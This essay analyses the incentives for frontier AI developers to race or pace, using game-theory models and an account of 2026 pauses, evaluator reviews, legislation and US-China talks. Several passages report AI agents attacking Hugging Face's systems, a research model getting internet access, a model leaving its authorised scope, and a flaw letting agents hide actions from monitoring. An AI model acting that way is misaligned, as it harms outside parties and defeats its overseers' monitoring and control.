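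A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), which is (1 − *g*)(α − β) slower. But racing exposes them to a hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes. If λ is constant above the threshold, joint pacing is better for both when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

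Firms that both start at the threshold can be in one of three situations:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), either firm does better by racing, so permanent joint pacing cannot last.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, joint pacing and joint racing can both last. The threat of a permanent race is enough to sustain pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a permanent race cannot last, because a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

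With the invented values α = 0.6 a year, β = 0.4 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.3, which correspond to annual chances of disaster of about 10% and 26%. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, because the firms give up less growth by pacing.

Rivals may not see each other's progress straight away, however. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag of *L* years and then becomes public when the firm deploys it. A firm that starts racing therefore gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. With a constant hazard, racing in this way is worth

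(1 − *e*⁻ᵃᴸ)/*a* + *e*⁻ᵃᴸ/*b*,

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ, *b* = *r* − α + β + λ, and *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. Pacing is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]. In the middle range of hazards, pacing lasts only if it is worth at least as much as racing.

With *r* at 0.3, pacing can survive a lag of up to about six months if the hazard is 0.12 (an 11% chance of disaster a year), and up to about 15 months if it is 0.15 (14% a year). At hazards of 0.3 or more, pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

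Secret internal models are a more serious problem than this extension implies. In it, hidden models earn nothing and endanger nobody until deployment, and firms cannot choose to hide them for longer. Real developers use unreleased models to help build the next one, so a cheater's advantage could grow while its model stayed hidden. The cheater could also wait to reveal the model until its lead was too large for a rival to close. The disaster could even happen inside the company before anyone outside knew the model existed.

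Pacing also depends on where the firms start. A model already above the safety threshold remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If safety is far enough behind, waiting sacrifices too much growth for too little protection, and the leader's best choice is to race. On this account, a slowdown is easier to sustain if developers begin it early.

### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt to the model in which firms stop for good. In their main example, the hazard during a race is 1, which gives a 63% chance of disaster within one unit of time. If news of a stop takes two units to arrive on average, both firms always race when each sees less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above about 17%, a permanent race becomes unstable, because a firm would gain by stopping first.

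The hazard in this example is so great that a small chance of cooperation is valuable, even with a rival that is 90% likely to be fanatical. If the hazard falls to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the necessary chance of cooperation rises to about 38%.

Faster monitoring can make restraint harder in this model. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two can agree to stop on the same date if news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to reach its rival. If the news arrives sooner, each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again only when the news arrives within about 0.56 units, which is fast enough for a firm to gain by stopping first. Better verification therefore cannot replace a minimum of trust, at least when stopping is irreversible.

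### The Manhattan Trap and the last move

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a different argument for restraint, starting from two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first and know what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman argue that on these assumptions a race threatens the states in it in three ways.

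- *War.* A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Good security would not remove the danger. If the rival can steal the research, the leader loses its lead, and if it can't, an attack becomes more attractive. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.
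- *Loss of control.* The winner could lose control of its own system. A decisive advantage makes this more likely, because it probably requires very rapid gains in capability, which leave little time to develop methods of control.
- *Concentration of power.* The few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. According to their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0 (their table swaps these two values). If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better once *p* exceeds about 11%,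 so imperfect verification could be enough to make it the better choice.

The low threshold comes from the large gap between 10 and 2. In another example from the paper, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it cares only about its own survival, it would race. Verification would have to bring the 20% below 10% to change its choice.

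Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. But the leading AI companies train general models, sell them to the public and use them to develop the next ones. An inspector who found a large data centre might not be able to tell which of these activities it was for.

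The assumption of a decisive advantage also creates a last-move problem. In a repeated game, the fear of later retaliation deters cheating, but rivals can't retaliate after a breakthrough that ends the game. With the 5, 3, 1 payoffs, if a developer otherwise discounts future payoffs by only 1% a month and the game has a 3% chance of ending each month, restraint is still the better choice when cheating takes up to 17 months to detect. If the chance is 20%, the limit is two months. A developer that could finish the breakthrough before anyone noticed would face no retaliation.

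Tan examines this final choice in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every kind of human cognitive work. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the first developer to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 1 and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each developer loses 20. Going first is then worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, while letting the rival go first is worth −10. Both figures include the same expected loss of 10 from a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of any size gives neither developer a reason to let the other go first.

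The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the developer doesn't. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −6. A developer that was more than 40% confident that its rival would wait should therefore wait too. This is again a trust dilemma, though waiting requires more confidence in the rival than the 11% in Katzke and Futerman's illustration.

Confidence in safety can undo this restraint. If a developer believes deployment is 90% likely to be safe, going first is worth 9 − 2 − 1 = 6, and it will deploy even if it is certain its rival would wait. Going first is therefore most tempting to the developer that is most optimistic about its own safety work, and that developer may be wrong. Sharing the prize would remove the temptation. In Tan's equations, a developer gains nothing by going first if it knows it will receive half the value of a safe AGI no matter who builds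 it.

### Conditions that favour restraint

| Condition | Why it helps | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals detect cheating quickly | A cheater gains less before the others respond | Developers hide internal models and use them for research |
| Developers expect the competition to continue for years | They have more to lose from a permanent race | One breakthrough could end the game within months |
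| Winning brings a small advantage, or the winner shares the prize | Cheating and going first are worth less | Developers believe that the winner takes everything |
| The outcome of a race is uncertain | Cutting corners improves a developer's odds by less | A breakthrough makes the route to the prize clear |
| All the developers think that racing is very dangerous | Each would rather pause than win a dangerous race | They disagree about the risk, or each thinks it is the safest |
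| Safety research advances quickly | Developers give up less growth by keeping pace with it | Capabilities are already far beyond what safety methods can handle |
| Few developers are at the frontier, and all of them take part | Fewer of them can break ranks | A capable developer stays outside |
| Each developer thinks the others might reciprocate | Slowing down is worth the risk of being alone | One of them seems willing to race whatever happens |

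## What developers did in 2026 when restraint was tested

If the incentive argument is right, we should expect a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind to refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic came close to adopting this as policy in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

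Anthropic's new policy would rarely require it to pause, because leads at the frontier last only months. After the revision, Anthropic still held one model back for four months and postponed the training of another. OpenAI halted training twice between July and October.

### Mythos and the employees' statement

In April, Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay probably cost Anthropic revenue, because customers could not buy the model. It did less to slow the race, because a developer can keep using an unreleased model in its own research.

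In July, employees of the frontier companies published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They said the world lacks the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down.

Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. These people had a say in whether their own companies paused, and they were asking a government to make it possible for everyone to pause, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

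By mid-August, Gao's own employer had paused some of its most important training without waiting for anyone else, which showed that he was wrong about short pauses.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that in response it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations.

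OpenAI was also worried about Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

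OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also announced that Astra had reached the critical level after all, and that it would release the model soon with limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI launched Astra within days.

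A second pause began on 20 September. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause lasted only 11 days, but it covered more of OpenAI's work than the two-week pause had and kept the company from using its best models to build their successors.

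OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Training had resumed 22 days earlier, so the disclosure took twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that had also paused, and relied on public statements to decide when to resume, would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

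Anthropic had taken similar steps over the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Amodei acknowledged that incidents like the one at Hugging Face had happened at Anthropic too, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*.

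These pauses count against the simplest version of the incentive argument, in which nobody ever slows down alone. They are weaker evidence that developers will give up a lead to be cautious. A company whose models break into other people's systems has its own reasons to stop and make repairs, such as lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust, which the two-player game leaves out. OpenAI resumed training once it had made the repairs, and as the company described it, the decision did not depend on whether its rivals had slowed down.

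### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek coordination with the rest of the world.

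Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Amodei thought companies should also begin setting standards together, but wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Competition law is the obvious difficulty, since rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

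At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He now agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In a longer reply a few days later, he said companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to act. He also said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially. But he did not offer to stop. "Progress has been rapid and will continue to be," he wrote, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

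Alberto reports that Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the exception. He implied that the industry did not need a common slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Forecasters can learn little from the endorsements. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both developers would gladly endorse a joint slowdown and then race anyway. Altman's promise on evaluators is better evidence, because outsiders can see whether he keeps it.

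### How much access the evaluators got

METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. In November they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was unflattering because Anthropic was calling for a slower pace. Anthropic let METR publish the estimate, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

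METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that their pilot review at OpenAI had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

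Both companies let in outsiders who found embarrassing things, which is more than public relations would require. But METR's work at Anthropic began a month before Amodei pledged permanent access, and it lasted 11 weeks. thezvi writes that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide and finds full access expensive and annoying.

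The shortfall matters because evaluators are the most likely source of verification. For rivals to trust a pause, someone has to be able to tell them when a training run starts and which jobs use which model. The two reviews mainly covered how fast Anthropic was moving and how secure OpenAI's systems were. They gave neither company a way to know promptly whether the other was training.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

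On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). No security incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI, and Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

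Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

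This case is the hardest for the incentive argument to explain. Anthropic had no breach to repair, and Amodei says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The February policy gave no reason to expect a delay in those conditions. Anthropic also didn't make the delay depend on its rivals. An earlier pledge to slow down had applied only if every rival did the same, and in June Tech Trenches dismissed it as a pledge the company would never have to keep.

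But the delay partly serves Anthropic's own interests. One purpose is to protect the new model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole them would have the model, and Anthropic would lose its lead over the thief. A developer that cared only about winning might also delay a training run until it could protect the weights from theft.

Anthropic is also trying out the 14-day wait before using a new model that advances the frontier for capability research. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has judged the model safe for internal use. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

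The 14-day bar on capability researchers using a new model would probably slow their work only slightly. Anthropic released new frontier models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finishes training them at the same rate, these researchers would have to use the previous model for 14 days out of every 48, or 29% of the time. Their work would slow by much less than 29%, because the previous model is nearly as good. The bar would have a larger effect if each model were much better at research than the last.

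Checking it would be difficult because Anthropic decides which jobs count as safety work, and the same experiment can often serve both purposes. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge which jobs qualify, but that he has not said that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which jobs used the new model.

### What kept moving

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Accounts differ on what it held back after that. Tech Trenches describes a hold on the general release of some newer models until Anthropic's software gets better at detecting misuse, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a hold on all new frontier releases.

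OpenAI launched Astra in September, between its two pauses. According to Siddiqui, demand for the model strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The restriction had nothing to do with safety, but it came in the same week that Altman talked about slowing down, so an outsider could easily have mistaken it for a safety measure.

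Google seems to have slowed down least. It rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a source hostile to Amodei's proposals. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Hassabis had said in January that he would probably back a pause if all his competitors joined it, but they did not, and Google did not pause.

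Google had shelved an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). This does not look like restraint, because Google followed it with four new models, and a developer may drop a model because it performs badly or because a better one is nearly ready. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Meta's delay of Muse is the only one of these decisions that a chief executive attributed to safety, and Zuckerberg mentioned it while arguing against a common slowdown.

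In the table below, a step is "matched" if a rival responded by doing the same but either company could still drop it.

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | February to June | Unilateral |
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, before 18 August | Unilateral |
| OpenAI holds its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Unilateral |
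| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported 31 August | Unilateral |
| Meta delays Muse | Reported 15 September | Unilateral |
| Anthropic and then OpenAI promise access to evaluators | From 12 September | Matched |
| OpenAI halts training and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Unilateral |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Unilateral |
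| Anthropic postpones pretraining | November to January at the earliest | Unilateral |
| Anthropic bars new models from capability research for 14 days | Trial announced 30 November | Unilateral |

Developers did not coordinate any of their steps, so the race continued uninterrupted. The only promise that a rival matched was to admit evaluators, which does not slow any developer down.

### What the delays cost

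Amodei called six weeks "substantial", and it is substantial relative to the leads he describes. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half of that lead. For a Chinese developer six to twelve months behind, it is between 12% and 23%. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about a quarter of a three-month lead. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

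The delays probably set the companies back by less than their full length, because neither company stopped all its research. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, a training run that starts six weeks late gets about 8% more out of the same compute, so the model arrives late but slightly better. The developer can also use the idle chips to run experiments or serve customers.

Anthropic's autumn releases and share price are not strong evidence that the delay cost it nothing, though critics cite both. The autumn models came out as usual, but postponing pretraining hurts sales only once the missing model would have been ready, which is some months away. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced many funds to buy them whatever they thought of the essay.

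A better objection is that nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the delay. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders have only the company's word for the original November date and for the day pretraining starts. On 26 October, before the planned start, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay a pretraining run "for more than a month". This gives some reassurance, because a false statement there could bring legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Outsiders cannot tell how long the run would have slipped anyway because of late chips or unfinished code.

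The delays were probably real, but they probably set developers back by weeks rather than months. The main exception is Mythos, where Anthropic gave up sales but kept using the model. No developer has yet accepted a delay in training long enough to lose its place at the frontier.

### Whether the aim is to bind rivals

Some critics think Anthropic's restraint is meant to win support for rules that would hold back its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let established companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but Tech Trenches says a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money.

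Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious, since Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to come close to a product launch or a fundraising event. But Anthropic launched models in June, September and November, filed for its listing in two stages and then went public, so almost any warning would have fallen near a commercial event. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

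Anthropic says openly that it wants to change what its rivals do. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it. He tells recruits who joined because of such a practice to let the companies they turned down know. thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to pursue this strategy, and so encourages its rivals to speed up too. In 2026 the strategy worked once, when OpenAI copied the evaluator pledge within days.

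OpenAI published its own appeal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the appeal included no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so a rival could have accepted it without changing its plans.

A developer may ask for common rules because it sincerely wants to slow down without losing its lead, or because it wants to hold back its rivals, so the request does not reveal its motive. The steps Anthropic took on its own are better evidence of sincerity because they restrict only Anthropic, but they are also the least demanding part of what Amodei has proposed. He wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

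## Whether governments would impose or broker a slowdown

The heads of several leading AI companies say they would accept a slowdown that also covered their rivals, but they cannot easily arrange one themselves. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. AI companies can lobby together for a limit, but an agreement on how fast each may improve its models would be legally risky.

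A lawful agreement would still not bind developers that did not join, and members could leave. Amodei argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A government can bind companies that would never sign voluntarily and penalise those that cheat. The US government matters most because American companies own all the developers usually counted as leading. Under the six-month rule, a US law could interrupt the race without China's cooperation.

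### Trump and the White House accord

Donald Trump has promised not to allow such a law. In November he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulations, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A binding slowdown would probably fail that test, since investors have valued AI companies on the expectation of rapid growth.

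The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

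A company can drop the accord without penalty, and nothing in it caps the growth of capability, so it is not a common limit. It could make a limit easier to introduce later, because all five developers usually named as being at the frontier signed it and outside auditors could do part of the verification.

Federal vetting of new models would be a stronger step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing, as for aircraft, for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. He welcomed an executive order by Trump as a small move towards a greater role for government, but wanted the government to go further.

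A hold on release alone wouldn't interrupt the race, but by November Amodei's proposals went further. They would require risk assessments for internal training and use, and would let the authorities block training if capabilities passed certain limits and safeguards hadn't improved to match, according to InfoCom. That power could slow the leading developers a great deal, depending on where the limits were and who set them.

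### Bills before Congress

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. If it passed, it would end the uninterrupted race.

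A bill that the industry drafted in October would do almost the reverse. It would override certain state AI laws and restrict the government's ability to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says this is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported. He doubts that the company will back a strong version of Amodei's ideas, and suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic endorses it.

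That would be a useful test, because Amodei's proposals are still an outline. He says passing as much of it as possible will be one of his top priorities. He also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, a position thezvi shares. If a weak federal law instead overrode state laws, it could remove the only way to impose a limit without Congress or the White House.

Congress may become more willing to act in 2027. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, describes the November midterm elections as a landslide for the Democrats, and VOA quotes one House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, calling for an urgent pause. But Trump has two more years in office, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a slowdown bill would need many Republican votes or for Trump to change his mind. Another serious incident could produce either. Without one, the race is more likely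 to continue because, as Amodei notes, Congress can take several years to act on a technology that changes completely in the meantime.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's most specific proposal is a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Amodei wants to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

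This would be much stricter than the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying, although Amodei said the company's wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If Anthropic finished a frontier model every 48 days, as its autumn releases suggest, its capability researchers would never use the newest one under a 60-day wait. They would be two models behind for the first 12 days after each new model was finished, and one behind for the other 36. Under a 90-day wait, they would be two models behind for 42 of every 48 days.

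Even so, the effect on progress might be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research speeds up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. A straight line through the two results implies that a 90-day wait would gain about six months, and a six-month wait about a year.

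In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. A rule that stopped all capability research during a wait for each generation would amount to a series of short pauses. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 60 days would add 360, which is close to the year Amodei wanted. However, his proposal doesn't stop research during the wait.

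Other critics object to the method as well as the length. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do. Developers could then continue dangerously with official approval. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on an agency declaring a model safe, but it matters less for a fixed wait, which applies regardless of test results.

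If Congress passed the 60-day wait, it would count as a coordinated slowdown because it would bind every leading developer and slow them somewhat. The forecast of an uninterrupted race would then be wrong, but by Gould and Bostock's figures superintelligence would arrive only about four months later, so anyone using the forecast to plan for very capable AI would hardly need to change the plan.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

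A US law would become less effective if Chinese developers caught up, so a lasting slowdown would probably require China to take part. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

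On 11 November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would go ahead in Shenzhen, with shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. Accounts of the summit describe the two leaders' conversation but mention no separate session at which officials compared testing methods. The dialogue took place on time if the leaders' talks count, but there is little sign that the technical part did.

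The main result of the talks was an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in a television interview, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi also told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

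Neither statement limits how fast anyone develops AI. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump announced "joint guardrails" while repeating that whoever wins the AI race wins (Frudd). An incident channel could still help later, because two governments that promptly tell each other about dangerous failures would have some shared evidence of the risk. Disagreement about the risk is one reason a joint pause is hard to sustain.

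### Whether China is racing for the same goal

Much of the American case against slowing down assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, which China's published plans only partly support. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and targets more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for superintelligence.

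Some Chinese developers have more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was artificial general intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that general intelligence was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence. American companies make similar statements, and the Chinese ones may likewise be meant to attract investors and staff.

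Limited access to chips restricts what these developers can do. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, a second-tier model that requires a licence. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He has an interest in saying that US policy works, but if he is right about the weak orders, they may indicate how China's government sees the race. A government that thought superintelligence was close and decisive would presumably want every good chip it could get. One that expected a long competition might accept slower progress now to stop depending on American suppliers.

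The evidence better supports the view that China wants to lead in AI and use it widely than the view that it is making an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first. It does not rule out a secret programme, and China's aims could change quickly if its leaders adopted the American view of what winning means.

### What chip controls do to a slowdown

Export controls can make it safer for American developers to slow down. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they take longer to catch up, and US companies can spend some of that time on safety. Amodei makes this argument for stricter controls. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and act against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). thezvi lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills he supports for this purpose.

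The administration has moved in the same direction for a different reason. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent presents the controls as a way to stay ahead. A longer lead allows developers to be more cautious, but the controls do not require them to be.

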